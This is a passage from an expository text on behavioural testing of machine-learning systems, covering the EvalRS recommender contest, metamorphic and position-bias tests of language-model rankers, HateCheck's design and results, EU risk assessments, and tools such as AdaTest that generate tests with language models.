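Several of RecList's creators organised *EvalRS* (2022), a public contest that scored recommenders on a suite of tests. More than 150 people in 50 teams took part. They had to suggest songs to users of the music site Last.fm, using a dataset of 119,555 users, 820,998 songs and about 38 million listening events.

The suite included the hit rate, the mean reciprocal rank, a test of how wrong the misses were and a test of how varied the suggestions were. It also compared results across slices by gender, country, the user's listening activity, the song's popularity and the artist's popularity. For each of these divisions, the organisers calculated the share of cases in which the system missed the hidden song, $MR$, for every group $i$ and added up the differences from the overall miss rate:

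$$\text{MRED} = -\sum_{i} |MR_i - MR_{\text{avg}}|$$

The best possible score on this fairness test is zero. A system that misses 90% of the time in one country and 96% in another, with an overall miss rate of 93%, scores −0.06. A system that never finds the right song for anyone scores zero, because it fails every group equally. The organisers knew that low accuracy made the fairness tests easier, so they gave a total score of zero to any entry below a minimum hit rate.

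Combining the tests into one score proved harder than designing them. In the first phase of the contest, the organisers simply averaged the results. In the second, they rescaled each result $m$ by comparing it with a basic system of their own and the best entry from the first phase:

$$\hat{m} = \frac{m - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

They then took a weighted average, intending to give fairness and the behavioural tests slightly more weight than accuracy. But a metric with a small gap between the basic system and the best entry in effect gets a large extra weight on top of the chosen one. Suppose the gap is 0.04 for hit rate and 0.004 for a fairness test. An improvement of 0.002 then adds 0.05 points on the first and 0.5 points on the second.

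Chia, Attanasio and colleagues (2023) reviewed the results in *E Pluribus Unum* and estimated that the fairness test for listening activity had in effect counted 14 times as much as the hit rate. Many teams had also submitted systems that only just cleared the accuracy threshold. The median hit rate was 0.0175, so a typical entry found the hidden song less than 2% of the time. The organisers thought the scoring had unintentionally encouraged teams to game the leaderboard.

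They proposed a different formula. It uses the strongest entries to estimate how much hit rate a system must give up to improve on another metric, then converts every result into units of hit rate before applying the weights. Under this formula, many entries that had scored zero for low accuracy ranked highly. The formula assumes that the trade-offs are linear, and it considers each metric only in relation to hit rate. Whoever runs the system must still decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness, because no formula can settle that.

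The winning team combined two types of recommender and added a penalty for unfairness during training. One of the two was fairer to less popular songs, but its wrong recommendations were further from the right ones. The organisers also asked contestants for new tests, and the one they judged best measured whether a user's recommendations were as varied as that user's own listening. This is a better expectation than "more variety is better", because somebody who plays only one genre doesn't necessarily want ten.

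For the 2023 edition, the organisers replaced the leaderboard with a half-day hackathon and planned to give prizes for new metrics, analyses and close examination of results. They also added information about lyrics, emotions and topics for about 361,000 of the songs, so that participants could test behaviour they could not test with the 2022 data (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2023, *EvalRS 2023*).

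### Changing the input to a language-model recommender

A language model can also act as a recommender if the prompt contains a user's history. Testers can then use metamorphic relations, which specify how the recommendations should change, or stay the same, when the prompt changes. They can check these relations without knowing the right recommendation.

Khirbat, Castells and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Recommender System*, gave GPT-3.5 the film ratings of users from the MovieLens dataset and asked for five recommendations. They then changed the prompt without changing the user's tastes, for example by turning 2 out of 5 into 4 out of 10, or by moving the whole scale up by one. The table compares each new list with the original. Kendall's τ measures how closely the order of items agrees, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

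| Change to the prompt | Overlap between lists | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt again) | 96% | 0.91 |
| Ratings multiplied | 81% | 0.48 |
| Ratings shifted | 82% | 0.50 |
| Random words inserted | 69% | 0.23 |
| Spaces inserted inside words | 49% | 0.06 |

Without the first row, a tester would blame the change for differences that arise even when the prompt stays the same. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) also repeats the unchanged prompt before reordering the options or reversing the framing of the question.

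Rewriting the ratings on another scale replaced about one recommended film in five and considerably reordered the rest. This looks like a real weakness of GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. The other two results are harder to judge because the extra spaces broke up film titles as well as ordinary words, and the published example of a prompt with random words also adds an instruction about the answer's format. A more basic problem with all three tests is that a different list isn't necessarily worse.

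Reordering the candidates gives a cleaner test. Many services use a conventional recommender to pick a few dozen candidates and a language model to rank them. The order of the candidates in the prompt should not affect the ranking. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, shuffled sets of 25 films or books 20 times and had three small open models rank them. They read the rankings directly from the models' probabilities, so random variation in the generated text could not affect the results. The average τ between rankings of the same items was only 0.58 to 0.70.

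They also tested three existing remedies. One, STELLA, estimates how a model favours each position and corrects for it. It achieved the best hit rate in all six combinations of model and dataset, but its rankings were by far the least consistent. With the model Mistral 7B on films, it raised the hit rate at five from 0.479 to 0.549 but lowered τ from 0.63 to 0.06. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the method that did worst on the invariance test. Some of that inconsistency may be harmless, since τ covers all 25 items and a user might see only the top five.

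The most consistent remedy is to ask the model for the best item, remove that item, shuffle the rest and repeat, which takes 25 runs for 25 items. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), by the same three researchers, instead presents a ranking system whose scores can't depend on the order in which the items are listed.

Testers can also alter the other parts of the prompt. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) varies the user's history and the item descriptions to check whether a recommender's uncertainty scores change in line with the quality of its rankings.

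### Building a choice that has a right answer

A tester can sometimes construct a choice with only one defensible answer. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for AI agents that buy things on a customer's behalf. The agent saw eight listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. Choosing any of the other seven counted as a failure.

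When one listing had a 1% discount and everything else was equal, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o about 25%. When the only difference was a rating 0.1 stars higher, the failure rate was 71.7% for GPT-4o, 28.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and zero for Gemini 2.0 Flash. An agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time. The agent had no reason to pick another listing in these tests, although missing a 1% discount costs the customer very little and failures became rarer as the differences grew.

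One reason may be position. In separate experiments with randomly arranged products, all three models tested favoured the top row, though they favoured different columns. Telling an agent to ignore position didn't help much. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the favoured row changed from the bottom to the top, so a shop or customer relying on tests of the preview version would have expected the wrong row to be favoured.

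These constructed choices are recommenders' closest equivalent to CheckList's minimum functionality tests. They show whether a system can handle an easy case, but don't establish what it should do when one product is cheaper and another has better reviews.

### What the tests take for granted

RecList's tests need good information about the items, such as prices for a price test or genre labels for a test of whether a suggestion belongs to the right genre. The extra data for EvalRS 2023 covered only about half the songs. A slice of "sad songs" leaves out every sad song without an emotion tag. If obscure songs are less likely to have tags, the test will be weakest on the music that recommenders already tend to neglect.

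The operator also has to choose the slices. A music service could have equal results for every group in the five divisions of EvalRS 2022 and still serve people who listen in a second language badly. The tests would miss this because nobody divided the data that way. RecList makes it easy to add a slice once someone has thought of it.

The measure of similarity is a subtler problem, because RecList by default learns it from the same shop's logs. Suppose a shop has always displayed a particular perfume beside its footballs. Some shoppers will click on both, the two products' vectors will move closer together, and the test will then treat the perfume as a near miss for a football. Items that few people view have too little data for a reliable vector. RecList lets a tester replace the default measure with an expert's classification of the products, and *E Pluribus Unum* suggests asking large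 language models to judge similarity. Either would at least be independent of the shop's past displays.

### What a fixed log cannot show

The most serious limit of testing on logged data is that the recommender's suggestions cannot change what the user does next. In use, people choose from what the system shows them, and the next version is trained on those choices.

Suppose listeners like two songs equally, but a recommender always suggests the first because it has a few more plays. If 60% of listeners accept the suggestion and the others pick either song at random, the first song gets $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$ of the plays. An accuracy test on the new log would count the recommender's top suggestion as right 80% of the time, up from about 50% before. The score rises because the recommender influenced what people played, although their tastes have not changed and the system has become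 no better at judging them.

Researchers can study such effects by replacing the log with simulated users who respond to each recommendation. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses about a million Amazon purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories as its starting point. The simulated shoppers accepted a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise chose for themselves from a mixture of popular, familiar and new items. The team retrained each of seven recommenders monthly over 24 simulated months.

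As shoppers relied more on recommendations, each person's purchases became more evenly spread across items, but under most systems the whole population's purchases became more concentrated. With LightGCN, which ended up suggesting only the 20 most popular items, the overlap between different people's purchases rose by as much as 110%. With Item-KNN, it fell slightly. The researchers had scored both systems in the ordinary way and found similar hit rates at ten, 0.596 for LightGCN and 0.573 for Item-KNN, so nobody could have told from those scores that LightGCN would make shoppers more alike and Item-KNN wouldn't.

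These results depend on how the simulated shoppers behave. Barlacchi and colleagues note that their simulation leaves out price, brand loyalty and a taste for novelty. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) uses more elaborate simulated users, modelled on psychology, who react to each list and carry their history forward, but a simulation can only include the reactions its designers built in.

Live experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning real users to different versions of a recommender. In one such experiment on a retail site, recommendations made individuals' purchases more varied but the population's purchases less varied, which agrees with the simulation's central finding. But live experiments are usually short, outside researchers need the platform's permission to run them, and the published results on variety conflict.

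With either method, a tester can turn a long-term effect into a behavioural test by stating an expectation. For example, customers' purchases should not become more than 10% more alike over two years. Barlacchi and colleagues could detect that effect because they had decided beforehand to measure how similar users were.

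## How do testers decide which behaviours to put on the list?

CheckList's ten capabilities helped people find more than twice as many serious bugs, but they are general categories for language tasks. None of them would prompt the developer of a hate speech classifier to test how it handles someone quoting an insult to condemn it. HateCheck is useful for studying how testers choose such specific tests, because Röttger and colleagues recorded where each of their tests came from.

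### How HateCheck's tests were chosen

HateCheck starts by defining hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members because they belong to it. The protected characteristics include age, disability, race, religion and sex, and broadly follow British, American and European law.

They then collected 59 candidate functionalities. Some came from earlier research, including taxonomies of abuse and studies of classifiers' mistakes. These studies had shown, for example, that classifiers struggle with negated phrases such as "I don't hate trans people".

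Other candidates came from interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations. Most of them monitor and report online hate, and several support victims or represent groups such as Muslims. Few of the interviewees had a technical background, but most had personal experience of online hate. The interviewers typically started with open questions about online hate, then asked what moderation systems get wrong and what an ideal system would do, whether or not anyone could build it. They looked for themes in the answers and turned them into functionalities.

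The interviewees complained most often that moderation systems flagged counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate. One said that "people will be quoting someone, calling that person out", and the system would then pick up the post. HateCheck therefore has one test for denouncements that quote hate and another for denouncements that refer to it without quoting it.

The paper's appendix gives the origin of every test. It cites the interviews for 13 of the final 29 tests, but they are the only source for just three: threats phrased as general statements ("We should get rid of…"), hate phrased as an opinion ("I think that…") and words with a letter missing. A single interviewee suggested the first two, explaining that people use such phrasing to avoid legal trouble. Counter-speech isn't one of the three because researchers had been reporting it as a source of errors since 2012. So the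 interviews added a few new items, but they mostly showed which known problems were bothering people.

### What the two filters removed

Röttger and colleagues kept 29 of the 59 candidates. They dropped anything that needed more than a single English text, which ruled out images, other languages and remarks that are hateful only in the context of a conversation. They also dropped any behaviour for which they could not write test cases with a clear right answer.

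HateCheck has no test for jokes because humour did not pass the second filter. Researchers had named humour as an important challenge, but people disagree about which jokes are hateful, and one interviewee called it "a value judgment thing".

Testers have a good reason to leave contested behaviour off the list. If reasonable people disagree about a joke, a "failure" shows only that the classifier's label differs from the tester's. But a classifier on a real platform has to label such jokes anyway, and without a test nobody will know how it labels them. The list may therefore omit the decisions that users argue about most.

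Testers could still cover some of these cases with invariance tests. They can expect a joke to get the same label whether it is about Methodists or Baptists, without deciding whether the joke is hateful. That expectation is harder to defend when one group suffers far more abuse than the other, because some people would then want the labels to differ.

The researchers also removed ambiguous sentences. Ten trained annotators labelled 3,901 test cases, with five annotators per case. For 22 cases, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers dropped those cases and all others built from the same templates, 173 in total, which left 3,728.

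Even the remaining answers are clear only under HateCheck's definition of hate. "You are human garbage" counts as non-hateful because it attacks a person, not a protected group. Wang and Song (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026) ran HateCheck on four language models in September 2026 and found 26 cases that all four got wrong. In 24 of them, the models labelled abuse as hateful when its target was an individual or a group without protected status. A platform that wants to remove all serious abuse might prefer the models' answers.

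### What the tests found

Röttger and colleagues tested two research models and two commercial services. The research models were versions of BERT trained on different collections of labelled tweets. The services were Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, and SiftNinja, from the company Two Hat. The table gives the accuracy of all four in per cent.

| Test | Correct label | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
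|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred ("I hate…") | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | non-hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | non-hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | non-hateful | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | non-hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
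| All hateful cases | hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All non-hateful cases | non-hateful | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Perspective recognised almost all open hatred but got only five of the 133 negated sentences right. It seems to have detected the hateful phrase but largely failed to account for the words that reversed its meaning. The interviewees were also right to complain about counter-speech, since Perspective wrongly flagged more than 80% of it.

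SiftNinja labelled nearly everything non-hateful, so its 96.2% on negated hate is not evidence that it handled negation well. It still flagged about 20% of the counter-speech that quotes hate, but only 9% of the actual hate, so a platform relying on it would have been more likely to act against someone quoting a hateful remark to denounce it than against someone making one.

The BERT model trained on the smaller collection also did much worse on cases about women, classifying 34.9% of them correctly, compared with 69% to 74% of the same sentences about each of the other six groups.

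Counter-speech remained difficult to classify for years. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that three open language models, Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5, misclassified 77% to 94% of the cases that quote hate. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services still flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs.

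The newest models do far better. The four that Wang and Song tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful cases) of 95.3% to 96.6%, though HateCheck has been public for years and some of its cases may have been in the models' training data. One of the four, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still flagged 27 of the 173 cases that quote hate, although its explanations showed that it had recognised the quotations. Two models missed hate against women more often than they missed the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of these two models, Hy4 Preview, described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech.

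Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt. This did not close the gap for women, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. It also made Hy4 Preview miss 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition doesn't list immigrants. The definition indeed covers national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, even though immigrants are one of the seven groups in the tests.

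### Taking the list to other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native speakers wrote all 36,582 cases, starting from the English ones and adapting them to each language and culture. The protected groups also varied by language, and lower-caste people, for example, appear only in the Hindi tests.

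The list of functionalities changed less. The researchers dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for innocent words that look like slurs, because most of the ten languages have no direct equivalents. They added tests for spellings specific to Arabic and Mandarin, such as the Latin-alphabet Arabic used in online chat. Each language ended up with 25 to 27 tests, most of them taken from the English list.

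The researchers ran the suite on a multilingual model trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. Its F1 score, which combines missed hate and false alarms into a number out of 100, was 84.7 on held-out Spanish posts but 69.5 on the Spanish tests. Its accuracy on negated hate ranged from 10% in Hindi to 44% in Mandarin. On counter-speech that quotes hate, its accuracy ranged from 10% in Arabic to 61% in Polish, though the Polish result is inflated because the model tended to miss hate in that language.

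The paper acknowledges that its choice of tests still rests partly on interviews held in an "anglo-centric setting". A native speaker can make a translated sentence sound natural in Hindi, but to learn what moderation systems get wrong in India, the researchers would have needed to interview people there, as they had in Britain, Germany and the United States.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) gave local experts more influence over its tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Experts in sociology and linguistics consulted each country's laws to decide which groups to include, and added people living with HIV for the Philippines and Vietnam and vulnerable workers for Thailand. The test sentences still came from 655 English templates. Among the models without extra training on hate speech, OpenAI's o3 had the best F1 scores, from 80 in Thai to 89 in Indonesian. Counter-speech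 was again the weakest area across these models, and negated hate was also difficult. With extra training, Google's open model Gemma overtook o3 in Thai and Vietnamese.

The Southeast Asian suite has no tests for posts that mix languages, although Ng and colleagues call mixing a frequent way to evade detection. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes the problem more generally, noting that resources built for individual languages do not cover such posts. Translating an existing list one language at a time is unlikely to produce the missing tests.

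### Other sources of test items

The easiest test to write is often one for a fault that has already happened. The developer copies the input that caused the fault, states the right output and reruns the test after every update. Microsoft's sentiment team did this before it tried CheckList. Such tests draw on the knowledge of customers and support staff, who see the system used in ways its developers may never have tried.

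But people can only complain about faults they notice. A shopper will notice a ridiculous suggestion but not a suitable product that the recommender never showed. Some users leave without complaining. Customer feedback had not stopped the commercial sentiment services from failing nearly every sentence with a negation at the end. HateCheck's interviewees were better placed than a typical customer because their work exposed them to many people's experiences, including those of people who might never have contacted a platform.

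General capability lists draw on the knowledge of language researchers, who will think to check for problems that customers are unlikely to report, such as poor handling of pronouns. These lists tend to miss problems specific to one product or community. The Microsoft team had to add its own heading for complaints such as "There was no AC", and HateCheck required categories that CheckList lacks.

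A company can also start from its own guidelines. Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) did this for an offensive-content detector at Microsoft, in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*. Their headings included insults, negation, violence, unsafe content and sexually suggestive content. They asked testers to write only offensive examples, partly because harmless text is hard to turn into templates and partly because missing offensive content mattered more to them than a few false alarms. That may suit the product, but because the tests contained no harmless posts, a detector that flagged everything would have passed, and the wrongful removal of counter-speech would have gone undetected.

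### The law as a source

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the risks that their services create. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. They must repeat the assessment every year, and also before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. The Act's four categories are:

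- illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression and non-discrimination;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

The assessment explicitly includes recommenders and must cover how their design contributes to these risks. CMPF, a European research centre on media freedom, notes that the Act also draws attention to legal but potentially harmful content. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, warns that recommenders designed to maximise time on a platform can encourage compulsive use.

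These categories bring in the concerns of legislators and the public, including people who have never used the service. They also make developers consider harms that a customer-satisfaction survey would not reveal. They don't help testers find ordinary faults that have no legal significance, such as recommending a second television to someone who has just bought one. Testers also still have considerable work to do to turn a category into a test.

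To test how well a video platform protects minors, a tester could create accounts with a stated age of 14, watch ten dieting videos on each, and expect no more than 5% of the next 200 recommendations to be about dieting. The Act doesn't specify the 5% limit, the number of videos or dieting as a topic to test. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* calls the Act's definitions of risk vague and describes systemic risk assessments as unknown territory for companies, researchers and regulators.

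This leaves platforms a lot of room to decide what counts as a risk. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, examined TikTok's assessment of risks to elections and civic discourse. TikTok spent eight pages on the subject, but defined the risk mainly as misinformation and left out manipulation of its recommender. A tester who followed that definition would have had no reason to check whether coordinated accounts could push a political video into other people's feeds.

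The Act's recitals, which explain the purpose of its rules, offer a partial remedy. They say platforms should "test their assumptions with the groups most impacted" by the risks, and involve outside experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. HateCheck's interviews are a small example of this.

### Two testers, one set of headings

Testers can agree on the headings and still get different results. Bhatt and colleagues had five people write templates independently from the same guidelines. Each produced 18 to 25 templates, which the researchers turned into thousands of cases. The same detector failed 38% of the cases in one set and 20% in another.

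The results under individual headings varied even more. On the first person's templates, the detector failed 32% to 46% of the negation cases, depending on the kind of negation, and 6% of the cases about unsafe content, such as self-harm or illegal drugs. On the second person's templates, it failed 2.6% of the negation cases and 28.3% of the unsafe ones. The first tester would have told the company to work on negation, and the second, on unsafe content. Adding more headings would not solve this problem, because it lies in the coverage within a functionality.

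The work was also slow. Testers wrote five to seven templates an hour and took between half a day and two days to complete a set. They found it hard to start from nothing, and because they couldn't see the detector's answers as they worked, they didn't know which templates were revealing anything. Despite the written guidelines, people could disagree about whether an example was offensive. Bhatt and colleagues also found no natural stopping point, since a tester can always write another template, and finding no faults in one round does not show that none remain.

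### Does a list make people notice more?

An experiment in software security suggests that a detailed list sometimes adds very little. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a short Java program with two security flaws. The program wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

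The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One received no special instructions, and another was told to look for security problems. The other two received the same instruction plus a checklist, one with 22 items and the other with only the seven relevant to this program. Both lists were based on a 78-item checklist from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, and both contained items pointing to the two flaws.

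| Participants who found the flaw | No instruction | Told to look for security problems | 22-item checklist | 7-item checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords in the error log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) | 16 of 35 (46%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated MD5 method | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) | 20 of 35 (57%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The plain instruction made a large difference, and the checklists added no significant improvement, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. For MD5, the tailored checklist was ahead by 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. More than half of the people with a checklist missed the passwords in the log, even though an item on the list pointed to that flaw.

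Some reviewers said they missed flaws because they had overlooked the relevant code or were concentrating on something else. Many who missed the MD5 flaw lacked the knowledge to recognise it, and one had considered MD5 a good choice. A few read the checklist only after finishing the review.

The security experiment and CheckList's user study set different tasks, so their results need not conflict. CheckList's participants had to invent tests, and without the list they rarely thought of pronouns or time. In the security experiment, the plain instruction already named the neglected heading, so it worked rather like a checklist with one item. Both results fit the idea that a list helps most when it names something people would not otherwise have considered, and much less when they are already looking for that kind of problem or wouldn't recognise it.

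### Does somebody have to know already?

A checklist contains only the behaviours that somebody has thought to test. Those that a development team overlooks are probably the same ones it overlooked when it chose the training data, so the system is more likely to handle them badly. Asking the same team for another hundred tests may do little to fill these gaps, but passing the longer list could make everyone more confident in the system.

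Developers can test for problems that other people have identified. HateCheck combined years of published research with the experience of 21 people, most of whom could not have built a classifier. No single developer was likely to have all of that knowledge. Many failures also involve problems that somebody has already described. Researchers had reported trouble with counter-speech eight years before Perspective failed more than 80% of the counter-speech tests, so a developer with the right list could have checked for it.

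This is a strong argument for sharing lists, but it depends on whom the testers consult and what they do with the answers. HateCheck's interviewees also described abuse that targets people for more than one characteristic at once. One said, "As a black woman, I receive abuse that is racialised and gendered." Röttger and colleagues recommended tests for this in future work but did not include any. Testers also cannot learn from interviews about behaviours that nobody has yet encountered.

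## Can language models propose tests that people did not think of?

Writing tests by hand is slow. A language model can produce hundreds of candidate tests at a time, and its training text covers many more situations than any one tester has met. It might therefore propose useful tests that interviews, complaints and general lists of capabilities would miss.

However, a proposed test can be new in several ways. It may be a new example of a known fault, such as another sentence where a sentiment classifier ignores "not". It may cover a new subtopic of a known concern, such as cancer survivors under fairness. Or it may reveal a kind of harm that nobody had named. Testers would still depend on prior knowledge unless models could reliably find these unnamed harms.

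### AdaTest's testing loop

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, presented a tool called AdaTest, in which a language model writes the tests and a person decides which to keep. They used GPT-3. For a sentiment classifier with three labels, the loop works like this:

1. The tester opens a topic, such as neutral statements about people's identity, and enters a few tests. One might be "I am a black woman", which the classifier should not label negative. It doesn't matter if the classifier passes them all.
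2. The software joins about seven of the topic's tests into a prompt. It favours tests that the classifier fails or nearly fails, and tends to put those last, where they have the most influence on what GPT-3 writes.
3. GPT-3 continues the list, typically 25 to 150 separate times. Each continuation is a proposed test.
4. The software runs every proposal through the classifier and ranks them by how badly it does. Here the score is the probability of "negative", the label that the classifier should avoid.
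5. The tester reads the top few, throws out the invalid ones and accepts the rest.
6. The tester groups the accepted tests into subtopics and chooses one to explore next. The accepted tests then feed the next prompt.

A tester gave a language model existing CheckList tests, and one round of its suggestions included "I am a racial minority", which Microsoft's sentiment service labelled negative. The CheckList tests had not revealed this kind of fault. The same round also produced "I am tired of being silenced", which the tester had to discard because "negative" is a reasonable label for it. The tester opened subtopics for race and immigration, and a few more rounds led to others on homelessness, disability and surviving illness.

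The loop can also lead from a mild weakness to more serious failures. One participant in a user study accepted four suggestions about negation in a row. The service's confidence that the sentence was positive was 0 for "This is not good", 0.28 for a complaint about pizza, 0.6 for a similar one about Thai escargot and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

All four sentences are negative, and the first alone would suggest that the service understands negation. The participant didn't need to suspect in advance that eggs or the word "very" would matter, because the ranking moved sentences that raised the wrong score to the top, and the next prompt built on them.

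Trying more tests also makes finding a failure more likely. Suppose a classifier fails on 3% of the valid rewordings of a sentence. Testing ten independently chosen rewordings gives a 26% chance of finding at least one failure, and testing 100 gives a 95% chance. Because the number of failures AdaTest finds depends on how many tests it tries, that number doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter them.

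### What the user studies measured

Ribeiro and Lundberg first compared AdaTest with CheckList. Ten people with a background in machine learning tested Microsoft's sentiment service and the sentence completions of GPT-2, an early language model. They had eight minutes for each topic with each tool. With AdaTest they found about five times as many failures per minute, including some in areas where tests with CheckList had shown very low failure rates. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

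The comparison was fair in several respects. The researchers gave CheckList a matching interface that showed results immediately, and they didn't count invalid tests or near-duplicates. But they also gave every participant a topic and four starting tests, so the fivefold gain is only for searching within a topic. The experiment can't show whether AdaTest helps anyone choose the right topic.

The second study involved 24 Americans with no technical background, half progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political comments that Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, would flag as toxic. Each person spent five minutes per topic typing comments and watching the score change, then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Everyone used the manual interface first, so practice may explain part of this gain. The researchers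 estimated that practice could account for at most a factor of 2.5, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

Participants wrote comments for their own side and also role-played the other side. Six more people then judged whether they might appropriately post the comments attributed to their side. They accepted comments written by political opponents only half as often as those written by people who shared their views. The panel was small, but the result makes sense. GPT-3 was the same in both conditions, but the person choosing among its suggestions differed. An outsider can quickly fill a topic with failures on sentences that the group would never say. Microsoft concluded that testing different perspectives requires testers with different experiences.

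### Letting the tester ask

In AdaTest, testers had to think of the first topics and tests themselves, and they could direct GPT-3 only by example. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes AdaTest++, a version in which testers can make requests in ordinary English, such as "Write sentences about friendship". A diagram of the topics shows how many tests have passed and failed in each. Testers can use a "Not sure" label to set aside cases in which they can't say what the right answer is.

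The researchers also watched six experts on the harms of algorithms test a sentiment classifier, and turned the experts' strategies into five reusable requests. One is for tests in a particular style about a particular subject, another is for sentences that fit a pattern, and a third is for a list of the different types of test in the domain. AdaTest could already suggest topics similar to existing ones, but testers could now ask for topics directly. Through these requests, less experienced testers could use some of the experts' knowledge of where to look.

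Six people from a large technology company, including software engineers and project managers, tried AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's sentiment service, and three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. They found 0.83 failures a minute on average. Earlier studies, which used easier tasks with a specific topic, had recorded 0.2 to 0.5 a minute with CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with AdaTest. The language model wrote 80% of the failing tests in the sentiment task and 64% in the question-answering task.

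Participants filed their tests under 26 topics. Some of the failures concerned Catholicism, abortion and gun control, which Rastogi and colleagues describe as under-reported in earlier research on bias. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these topics people would have reached with the original AdaTest.

The origins of the topics are more informative than their number. The sentiment testers were given 13 identity categories from earlier research and explored little beyond them. The other three began mostly with their own experience. One tested arithmetic because a children's maths textbook was nearby. As the session went on, more of the ideas came from surprises among the model's suggestions. One tester was looking for a different fault when the bot answered a question by repeating it, and opened a new topic for that. The tool had exposed a fault the tester wasn't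 looking for, but the tester still had to notice it.

Testers could also use the tool to confirm what they already believed. Two testers looking for arithmetic mistakes didn't save the sums the bot got right. Another asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons, but not for neutral sentences about Mormons, which would have shown whether mentioning the group was enough to cause the error.

### Taking the tester out

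*AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process for sentiment analysis and for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. A large language model writes templates and their correct labels. Software fills the templates, then adds synonyms, mentions of social groups, typing errors and deliberate attacks. Five trained classifiers then vote on the labels. If all five agree with a label, the software drops the case as too easy, and if most disagree, GPT-3.5 rewrites it.

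Four small sentiment classifiers failed 31% of the resulting cases on average, compared with 16% of CheckList's. For the similarity task, the figures were 35% and 18%. These higher failure rates don't mean that AutoTestForge found twice as many faults, because two of the four models tested in each task were also among the voters. Suppose one of those two models gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. The voters can't agree unanimously on any of those 100, so the software doesn't drop them as too easy. If it drops 600 other cases, the model's failure rate rises from 10% to 25%, although its mistakes are the same. The deliberate attacks raise the rate further.

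Xing and colleagues also compared templates written by people with templates written by language models, expanding both in the same way. When the models being tested were large language models, the human templates revealed more sentiment errors (35% against 20%). The researchers suggest that a model's templates stay close to the patterns in its training text, while people write more unusual ones. But the models' templates did better in the similarity task, so this explanation is at best partial.

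### Searching for the worst answers

AutoTestForge writes its templates without seeing how the system being tested responds, whereas *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) uses each answer to decide what to try next. People first describe the possible inputs as a set of features. For an in-car assistant that recommends places to visit, these include the type of venue, the cuisine, the rating, the politeness of the request and distortions such as missing words. One combination becomes the request "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". There are more than 11 million possible combinations, too many to try them all. The software scores the assistant's replies, favours the combinations with the worst scores, swaps features between them, changes a few at random and tries again.

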